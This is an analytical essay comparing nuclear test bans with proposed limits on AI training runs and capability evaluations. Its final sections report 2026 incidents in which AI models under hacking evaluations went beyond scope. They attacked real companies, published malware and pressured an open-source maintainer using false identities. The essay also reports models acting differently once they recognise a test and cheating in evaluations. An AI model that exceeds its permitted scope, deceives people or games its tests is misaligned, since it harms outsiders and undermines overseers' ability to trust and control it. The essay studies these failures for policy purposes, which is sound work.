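Like the 1963 treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids any nuclear weapon test or other nuclear explosion, but its ban applies everywhere. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. According to *Article I*, a US government analysis of the treaty's central obligation, American negotiators decided from the start that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems.

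The zero-yield standard comes from the negotiations. In 1995 the Clinton administration decided to insist that the ban cover even hydronuclear tests, very small explosions that reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Arms Control Association says all the major negotiating parties understood the treaty to ban these tests and to permit subcritical experiments.

The US analysis lists a great deal that remains legal:

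- **Research:** Laboratories may model explosions on computers, carry out subcritical experiments and use lasers to fuse pellets of fuel a few millimetres wide. Some of these activities release nuclear energy, but the United States does not count them as explosions.
- **Weapons work:** The United States reads the treaty as allowing it to design, develop and produce nuclear weapons, replace their parts and test components in flight, as long as it causes no nuclear explosion.
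- **Preparations for a test:** Negotiators rejected a ban on preparations as unnecessary, hard to define and costly to verify. The United States also wanted to be able to resume testing if it ever withdrew.
- **Use in war:** The treaty does not restrict it.

The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* bans only nuclear explosions, which are one way of proving a weapon, but its purpose is broader. In the preamble, the parties recognise that ending these explosions would help disarmament by "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" and would stop the development of advanced new types. The treaty does not forbid weapons design, but its parties expect the ban to limit new designs. It can do so only to the extent that designers need explosions to trust a new weapon because other ways of proving it fall short.

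### Did the bans slow new designs?

Military planners thought a ban on all testing would slow weapons development. When Kennedy took office in 1961, the three nuclear powers that had been negotiating a ban were observing a moratorium, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it was delaying this work. A panel of experts under the scientist James Fisk agreed that a test ban could hinder weapons development but thought the government should weigh this against the other risks.

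The treaties of 1963 and 1974 didn't stop testing, and they seem to have had little effect on design. About three-quarters of all nuclear tests took place underground, including most of those after 1963. The 1974 treaty delayed its yield limit by almost two years, which gave both countries time to test their next generation of large weapons. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that high-yield tests just before the deadline had provided enough data to certify the yields of the warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles and of the B83 bomb. Between the deadline and ratification, the United States carried out about 220 more underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. More accurate missiles also reduced the need for very large yields, and better extrapolation methods let designers learn more about large weapons from smaller tests.

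A table from a 2002 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which the Arms Control Association reproduces, helps explain why the yield limit changed so little. The academy judged that a country could develop and certify a simple, bulky fission weapon with subcritical experiments alone. An experienced country could partly develop the primary of a thermonuclear weapon with explosions of up to one or two kilotons, which it might be able to hide. Fully developing and testing new boosted and thermonuclear designs would take explosions above 20 kilotons. A 150-kiloton limit still allows many tests of that size, which a ban on all explosions would forbid.

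The case that the comprehensive ban slowed design is therefore much stronger. It rests partly on expert judgement, including the academy's 2012 finding that even experienced powers would probably need more tests for new types of strategic weapon. The ban probably restricts newer nuclear powers even more, because they have less test data to extrapolate from and many have not yet mastered boosting. The Arms Control Association says only that the ban makes it "more difficult, although not impossible, to develop, prove, and field" new warheads.

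It is hard to say how much of this restraint comes from the treaty. The Soviet Union and the United States had stopped testing before 1996, as the Cold War ended and demand for new warheads fell. The treaty has also never entered into force.

Some critics think other countries have found a way round the treaty. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) cites declassified US intelligence reports from the 1990s on Viktor Mikhailov, then a senior Russian nuclear official. According to the reports, Mikhailov defended hydronuclear experiments as a way to keep designing warheads, including new types, within the treaty. If Russia has done this, it has had an option that the United States gave up.

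The Arms Control Association replies that such experiments could at most validate an unboosted fission weapon yielding some tens of tons, which no advanced nuclear power needs. Mark Schneider favours renewed testing and the association opposes it. The academy's table, which predates the current dispute, is closer to the association's view. Hydronuclear experiments might help with safety or small design questions, but they are a poor substitute for testing a new thermonuclear weapon.

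### Testing since October 2025

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's 187 signatories are still bound not to defeat its purpose, and its monitoring network is more than 90% complete. As of December 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century.

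In October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". He said in an interview the next day that Russia and China were already testing in secret. That same day, the United States cast the only vote in a United Nations committee against an annual resolution supporting the moratorium and the treaty. The Arms Control Association estimates that preparing even a simple demonstration explosion would take at least 18 months, and that a fully instrumented test could take three years or more.

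The accusation against Russia was several years old. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) quotes a 2020 State Department finding that Russian experiments had "created nuclear yield". But in the same finding, the department acknowledged that it did not know how many of the 2019 experiments, if any, had been self-sustaining. This matters because a subcritical experiment can also release some nuclear energy. According to another article from the Arms Control Association, the current American suspicion is of supercritical tests, which have a self-sustaining reaction, inside steel vessels underground. The article notes that the United States conducted its own hydronuclear tests during the 1958 to 1961 moratorium to check that warheads were safe against accidents.

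The accusation against China became specific in 2026. According to the Hoover Institution, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said on 6 February that China had conducted nuclear tests that produced a yield, including one on 22 June 2020. His colleague Christopher Yeaw said on 17 February that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded the event at magnitude 2.75 and that it was almost certainly an explosion. ARY News reported in *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* that Yeaw also said the United States would return to testing, though not to huge atmospheric explosions.

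Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's monitoring organisation, disagreed about the strength of the evidence. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a briefing from the arms-control group Deep Cuts, quotes him as saying that the data alone could not establish with confidence what caused the two small events the network had recorded. Inspectors might settle such a question by visiting the site, but they have no right to do so until the treaty enters into force.

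The magnitude of 2.75 is also a poor guide to yield. Khalturin and colleagues derived a formula for the strongest signal an explosion in hard rock can produce, and by that formula, reaching 2.75 would take at least two or three tons of explosive. The actual yield could be far higher if China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Khalturin and colleagues estimate that a fully decoupled explosion of about 5 kilotons would have a magnitude of only 3 to 3.5.

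American scientists are trying to narrow this uncertainty. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US warheads, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) described it as a non-nuclear experiment to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects it to the alleged Chinese tests.

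A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites. Visits to test sites could help if inspectors were allowed to bring the right equipment. The Arms Control Association proposes neutron detectors, which could show whether an experiment had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, even one too small for distant seismometers to identify.

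## Measurements of training: the case for the training run

The 1974 treaty limited weapon tests by a single number, and a training cap would do the same for training runs. A large run is costly and distinct enough to suit such a limit, and the developer can calculate its size before starting. Bigger runs have tended to give more capable models, but the developer can't be sure beforehand what a particular model will be able to do, much as a bomb designer couldn't be sure how a test would turn out.

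### How to count a training run

A rough formula gives the size of a pre-training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is approximately the number of operations the chips do per parameter for each token. They do two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

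For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, the sum is:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100 chips would take more than twelve years to finish this run. Sixteen thousand would cost about $500 million and take less than five days, if they lost no speed by working together.

The run uses about six times the compute allowed by the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the cap limits only the product of parameters and training tokens, the developer could comply by keeping all the parameters and cutting the text to about 2.4 trillion tokens, or by keeping all the text and shrinking the model to about 11 billion parameters.

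A developer can read FLOP from its own records, whereas seismologists had to infer kilotons from distant shaking, using constants that depended on the rock. Counting FLOP still requires some conventions. Chips perform more operations per second on less precise numbers, so Scher and colleagues would count either the operations in the format used or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards successful attempts at a task, also complicates the count because the model generates its own practice answers. Each token it generates takes roughly two more operations per parameter, which the formula leaves out.

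### The 150-kiloton limit as a precedent

Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit as a precedent for their cap. They say its purpose and effect were to "at least somewhat hinder" the development of larger warheads. They argue that AI models likewise need larger training runs to become more general and capable, and therefore more hazardous. They also expect a cap to make it less likely that a developer accidentally crosses an unforeseen capability threshold and can't go back, a benefit they admit has no nuclear parallel.

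They would rather limit capability itself, but nobody can predict it with confidence, so they limit computation, which is easier to define and measure. That unpredictability is also the best reason for treating the training run as the test. If developers knew beforehand what a model would be able to do, they would learn as little from a large run as Los Alamos would have learned from testing the uranium gun bomb.

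The precedent is weaker than it looks, because kilotons measure an explosion's output, while FLOP measure an input to training. A 300-kiloton warhead releases twice the energy of a 150-kiloton one regardless of who designed it, but two models trained with the same number of FLOP can differ greatly in capability. The most literal nuclear equivalent of a FLOP cap would be a limit on the plutonium in each device, which no test-ban treaty has imposed.

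Scher and colleagues mention another precedent that may fit better, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It limited the displacement of warships, and the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large ships to comply. The draft cites the treaty to show that a limit can be set below what countries already have. The treaty also looks a good deal like a cap on the computation used to train a model, because displacement is a property of the ship as built, and the treaty restricted shipbuilding rather than sea trials.

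### What remains after the run

A nuclear test destroys the device. The country keeps the measurements and a design it can trust, but it still has to manufacture every weapon. A training run produces a model that the developer can copy and use.

A training run also differs from a nuclear test in its aim. The scientists at Bikini set off Bravo to get data. A company learns from a frontier run too, but it pays for months of training mainly to have the model at the end. The length of a run also makes it look more like production than a test. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. During that time the developer can save a copy, try it out, and stop or change course, which is impossible during an explosion.

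Uranium enrichment, which Belfield compared with training, fits these facts better. Enrichment is slow and gradual, and its product has several uses. A country can put enriched uranium into a reactor or, after more enrichment, into a bomb, and a developer can post-train one pre-trained model into several different products. But the comparison fails once the product exists, because a trained model costs almost nothing to copy.

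Scher and colleagues reason about training as if it were manufacture, even though their precedent is a limit on tests. They want training to stop before it produces a dangerous system. If a model could cause a catastrophe when run, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require more invasive measures. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using those weights, and their draft is meant only to prevent large modifications, through a lower cap on post-training.

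A test ban that comes too late to stop a particular test is in a better position than a training cap that comes too late to stop a particular run. A country with a proven design still needs fissile material for every copy, and other treaties can restrict that material. Once a model has been trained, the only similar barrier is the chips that people need to run it.

### Small runs and subcritical experiments

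Developers usually forecast the results of a large run before starting it. They train a series of small models and extrapolate, usually from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens in the test material. Lower is better. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

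In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls as a power law in computation, data and parameters, according to CoRecursive, a software podcast. For computation, a simple version of the law is:

L = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the computation, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to small runs. If α were 0.05, ten times the computation would lower the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times would lower it by about 21%. The law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a developer can plot a few small runs and extend the line to a large one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training.

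These small runs resemble subcritical experiments in some ways. Developers do them to learn, not to obtain a useful model, and a training cap would still allow them. If forecasts from small runs were good enough, a large run would produce few surprises and would look less like a test and more like building to a known design.

However, no physical boundary separates a run of 10²⁰ FLOP from one of 10²⁵ in the way the chain reaction separates a nuclear explosion from a subcritical experiment. The larger run is the same process continued for longer, with more parameters and data. Small runs may therefore have more in common with low-yield tests than with subcritical experiments, and the US National Academy of Sciences thought low-yield tests could be used to partly develop the primary of a thermonuclear weapon. Any cap above zero is a point chosen on a continuous scale, like the 150-kiloton limit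 negotiated in 1974.

Some improvements also don't show up in small runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses algorithms whose benefit grows with the size of the run. In an example with invented numbers, a technique called mixture of experts makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who tried it only at the smaller size might reasonably drop it, so ideas of this type have to be tested in a large run. Weapon designers had a similar difficulty with boosting.

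### What OpenAI's loss figures showed

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its own models over four years. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare their models by loss and to base shared safety standards on it. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

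A limit on loss is closer to the 150-kiloton limit than a limit on FLOP is, because loss and explosive yield are both results. It also accounts for better algorithms. A developer that halves the computation needed to reach a given loss can reach a lower loss within the same FLOP limit, but a loss limit still stops it at the same point.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, a forecast that is specific about loss but vague about ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's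 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

Nuclear designers were pleased to predict a yield to within 25%, and yield was close to what their government wanted to know. An AI developer may predict the loss more accurately than that and still not know whether the model will be able to prove theorems or break into computers. This supports Scher and colleagues' claim that nobody can confidently predict capability, even though forecasts of loss have a long record.

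In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the OpenAI data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but would take about one year at the later rate.

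Extending the old trend into 2026 would have produced a badly wrong forecast. But the break doesn't refute the power law, because the trend plots loss against date, while the power law relates loss to computation. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP instead of dates. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in loss came from larger runs, which a training cap would have prevented, and how much came from better methods, which a cap might not have prevented.

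gw offers an explanation that involves both. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years. Once it had solved the problem, it applied two years of accumulated research at once and made use of computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. If it is right, the sudden fall in loss was mostly a delayed one.

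The data also have weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. The sample of code is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase, a blog that follows AI, doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

### Capability without more FLOP

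Better algorithms reduce the computation that a given capability requires. Scher and colleagues estimate that this requirement has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 months, and after five years it would need less than 1/200 of the original computation. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, alone cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well as training.

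The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests weakened similarly, because designers learned to get more information from smaller tests. But they still had to extrapolate to the large warhead they wanted, whereas an AI developer with a better algorithm can produce the more capable model itself in a training run below the cap.

Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that this effect is now large. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent progress came from algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he still regards computation as an important foundation of AI development, but thinks regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI speeds up research.

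backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes post-training and calls it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computation. This may be too gloomy. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, points out in reply that McCandlish said "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may well have used more. And even a model that took a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP would be ten times over the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Their low cap still has some margin, but algorithms are using it up.

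Post-training can raise capability while the loss from pre-training stays where it was. In reply to Pachocki, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the same models' scores on an index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
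| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model with a distinctly lower loss, scored 10 points above GPT-4o. A bigger pre-training run helped, but in this comparison the newer kind of post-training helped more. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

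A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes two further objections from Kaplan to such a limit. A developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models will act against their makers' intentions. Kaplan is not a neutral critic, since Anthropic has its own preferred way of slowing the field, but the scores for o3 and GPT-4.5 are strong evidence for the main objection, that a loss limit can stop the less capable model and let through the more capable one. This objection applies less to a FLOP cap that counts post-training, though it would help to know how many FLOP the step from GPT-4o to o3 took.

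Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress could continue under a limit on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of those models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says this is far from certain, especially if a limit pushed developers to find other ways to improve.

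Extra reasoning at the time of use can also add abilities without a new training run, and it takes far less computation than training. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would use about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning, which is about two billionths of its training computation. A user might devote that much to one hard problem, and it would not show up under any limit on training.

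Capability and loss have diverged in both directions. Loss changed little between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Another Epoch AI analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, finds no such acceleration on a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because reinforcement learning had not focused on working under those limits.

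In 2026, by contrast, loss fell much faster, but two indices of capability stayed on their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the mismatch. If so, the training run alone doesn't determine how capable a model is, because capability also depends on how much computation people later spend using it.

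### The nuclear questions applied to a run

The training run differs from a nuclear test more than its cost and size would suggest on all the questions drawn from the nuclear record except detection.

A training run only partly shows whether a design works. The developer can watch the loss during training, and if gw is right about OpenAI's two lost years, success isn't guaranteed. But the loss doesn't show whether the model can write a working computer virus or help a chemist, so someone has to try the model to find out. The Trinity test put the design into operation and gave the scientists their evidence at the same time, whereas AI developers may finish a run without knowing most of what the model can do.

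The training run is more like a nuclear test as a source of data for the next design. Each large run adds a point to the trend line developers use for forecasts, and it shows which algorithms still work at scale. Unlike a nuclear test, it also produces a model that can help design its successor. For this reason, Kaplan wants developers to track how much AI accelerates AI research. A training cap would probably slow later development more than a test ban does, because developers would lose both the data from the run and the model's help.

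Whether a run can do harm depends on the kind of training. In pre-training, a model predicts stored text and cannot act on anything else. In reinforcement learning, it carries out tasks in environments that engineers have built, some of which are flawed. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and, according to 凤凰网科技, has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents. Training can give a model bad habits that cause damage when it later acts in other settings. Unlike the harm from Bravo, which came from the explosion itself, most of the danger from a training run comes from the model it produces.

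A training run does little to display a company's strength. A rival learns far more from a released model than from news that a run has ended. Companies also usually keep their FLOP figures secret. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's would hurt the company competitively, and Pachocki had the same worry about publishing OpenAI's loss figures. Both published anyway, to influence how the industry and governments limit AI.

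The training run is least like a nuclear test on the last question, whether anyone can have a usable system without going through the stage. South Africa built six bombs without a known nuclear test, but every usable model has to be trained by someone. A developer can avoid doing a large run itself by downloading weights another company has released or by post-training an older model, but an earlier run had to produce those weights. In this respect, training corresponds to making the fissile material or building the bomb.

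## Controlled trials: the case for the capability evaluation

Developers learn most of what a trained model can do from capability evaluations, which are usually sets of scored tasks. They may run the evaluations themselves or give the model to a government institute or a specialist company. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that safety testing comes before a model's release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". Los Alamos tested the implosion bomb for much the same reason.

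Capability evaluations inform two decisions that nuclear tests also informed. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards, which is a kind of certification. It can also use them to design the next model, changing the training to correct any weaknesses it found.

But weapon laboratories usually hoped the device would work, whereas people who test a model for dangerous abilities usually hope to find none. In that respect, these evaluations resemble the safety tests of Project 56, where scientists hoped for little or no nuclear yield.

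### A test of hacking ability

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, examined how well Anthropic's new Claude Mythos Preview could break into computer systems. AISI's write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of trial.

The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model succeeds if it retrieves a piece of data, the flag, hidden in a vulnerable system. AISI sorted the challenges into four levels of difficulty. At the two harder levels, it averaged five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

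These challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack on a company requires dozens of steps across many machines. AISI also used simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. No earlier model had completed them all. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

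Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the range's ordinary office computing section, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges, according to The Decoder, and finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts.

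With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. A standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and from about 26% to 88% for six. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is somewhat better evidence that the model had improved.

Evaluators could run many more trials than nuclear laboratories could. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, ten attempts at 100 million tokens each would take about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/45,000 of the compute used to train it. When Anthropic searched its records in July 2026 for cybersecurity evaluations that might have reached the internet, it had 141,006 runs to review, almost 70 times the number of nuclear tests in history.

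### What a score can and cannot show

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes evaluation results as lower bounds on a model's capabilities. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators didn't find the right way to ask.

Suppose that s(e) is the share of tasks a model completes under method e, where a method is a particular combination of prompts, tools and computing budget. The most that anyone could get out of the model is then:

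s* = the maximum of s(e) over all possible methods

Evaluators try only a few methods. Apart from luck in small samples, the best score they see can equal s* but not exceed it. Someone who later writes better prompts, connects the model to better tools or pays for more tokens may get a higher score from the same weights.

The computing budget alone considerably affects how well a model performs. Mythos Preview's results on the ranges were still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected them to keep improving beyond that. In a later study, AISI found that raising the limit on computation changed both how capable models appeared and how fast the frontier appeared to be moving.

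An estimate of Trinity's yield might be too high or too low, but the explosion is over and nobody can get more energy out of it. A capability evaluation can become out of date while the model stays the same, because people can find ways to get more out of the model. An evaluation is therefore a good basis for warning that a model can already do something, but a poor basis for promising that it will never be able to.

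Even a success needs checking, because a score that includes cheating may overstate the skill the task was meant to measure. AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A success without cheating may still not carry over to harder conditions. AISI points out that its ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The evaluation therefore showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones.

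Evaluations are also limited because evaluators mostly find what they have thought to look for. In September 2026, Anthropic admitted that its testing before release had shown no sign of the behaviour that caused that year's incidents. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model recognises that it is in a test, its behaviour becomes weaker evidence of how it would act in real use. Weapon designers also had to judge how closely a test resembled use, but a warhead could not recognise a test and change its behaviour in response.

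### When tests reached real systems

Evaluators want to know the most a model can do, so they often switch off the filters that block hacking in released versions. In 2026, several models they tested this way went beyond the exercise and attacked outsiders' computers.

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, announcing that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records, found three incidents in July and a fourth in August, and published an assessment of them in September.

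In all four, evaluators gave a Claude model a capture-the-flag challenge and told it that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misconfiguration in an environment built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

The harm varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
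- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used what it learned from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

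In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, which was arguably reasonable. By September, it had rerun the models from various points in the original runs. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the network was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

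The reruns support the later explanation, at least for Mythos 5, because a model that had made an honest mistake should have changed course as evidence of the mistake grew. The open connection still mattered, and Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

AISI had an incident of its own in July, during tests it had deliberately connected to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute wanted models to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. It ran a new cyber range and an older one 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs a model acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten to Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into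 a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

AISI gives several causes. The task was very hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions made it appear that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the models what internet use was allowed or set up live monitoring. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions are only part of the explanation.

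Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the worst run with a simulated internet, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with all 16 pieces. Five of the other six models they compared also frequently attacked in situations where the models themselves said an attack would do harm. Only questioning these models would have given a much more reassuring result than observing them do the task.

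Other developers had similar trouble. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had taken the other two of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI counted. In a separate test at Irregular, another misconfiguration gave OpenAI models internet access, and one broke into a real website whose address matched the name of its fictional target. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had done the same to three companies.

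Evaluation can therefore do harm itself, as the Castle Bravo test did, though none of these incidents approached Bravo's scale. The harm is also easier to separate from the trial's purpose. An atmospheric nuclear test can't produce its data without an explosion that spreads fallout, but AISI and Anthropic could have measured how well their models capture a flag without the models attacking strangers.

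### The argument against banning evaluations

The obvious objection to a rule that forbids evaluation but not training is that developers and governments would know less about which models are dangerous, even though the models would still exist.

A nuclear test ban has less of this problem. A government that can't test a new warhead has reason not to rely on it, since the warhead may fail. An AI developer that can't evaluate a new model may still find that it writes good software and answers customers well. The developer wouldn't know about the model's less welcome abilities, but it could still sell the model. Lawmakers could prevent such sales by making evaluation a condition of release, but if they also banned evaluation, they would in effect ban release.

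The scope of such a ban would also be hard to define. Anyone who gives a model a difficult task learns something about its abilities, whether the purpose is to test the model or to get the work done. A developer that stopped running formal evaluations could still learn much of the same information, though less systematically, by using the model.

The behaviour in the summer's incidents came to light during evaluations, although a supporter of a ban might point out that those of early 2026 had failed to predict the incidents. Anthropic then built new evaluations to reproduce the behaviour. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far these figures apply outside a simulation, but without evaluations it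 would have had much less evidence about whether its newer models were any better.

A more promising reply is to restrict only the evaluations that can reach the outside world. Testers have already begun to do this themselves. After the incidents, Anthropic paused cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models by outside testers, and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the terms on which they resumed. By default, evaluators must work in a sealed environment with no internet access, and check before every evaluation that it is sealed. They must state what is in and out of scope, confirm that the task has a solution and monitor the run in real time. Anthropic considers each exception for internet access individually, and asks whether the evaluators can reliably detect and halt a model that goes out of bounds.

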